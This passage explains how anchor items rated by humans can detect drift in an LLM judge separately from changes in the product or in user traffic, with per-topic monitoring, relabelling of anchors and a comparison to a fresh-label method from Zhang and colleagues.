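A judge can change on only one topic. If it becomes 0.25 stricter on programming answers, and these make up a sixth of the anchors, the average anchor score falls by only 0.04. The main monitor tracks each topic separately, so it measures the full 0.25 drop and is likely to raise an alarm first. Li acknowledges that combining topics makes the anchors less sensitive to local changes, but the greater danger is that the team will blame the product for a change in the judge. Separate anchor e-processes for each topic would help, although they would need more anchors and higher thresholds.

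Changes in what users ask can also lower the average score while the anchors remain stable, which leads to a "system" verdict. This verdict is correct under Li's definition of system drift, which includes changes in the incoming items, but the team would have to rerun fixed prompts to find out whether the product itself has got worse.

Human standards may change as well, so Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically. Private anchors avoid a further risk with public datasets, where a new judge may have trained on the same items and ratings. Its anchor scores could then move closer to the human ones without a similar change in its scores on new outputs.

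A team that can collect human labels regularly could use the method from Zhang and colleagues instead. Fresh labels reflect current traffic and correct for changes in the judge, so the team doesn't need a rule to decide which alarm came first. In the language-model experiment, the method needed about 500 human labels before it raised an alarm, whereas Li's anchors need 200 rated items at the start. The method also depends on the raters staying consistent, since stricter raters would make an unchanged product appear to decline.
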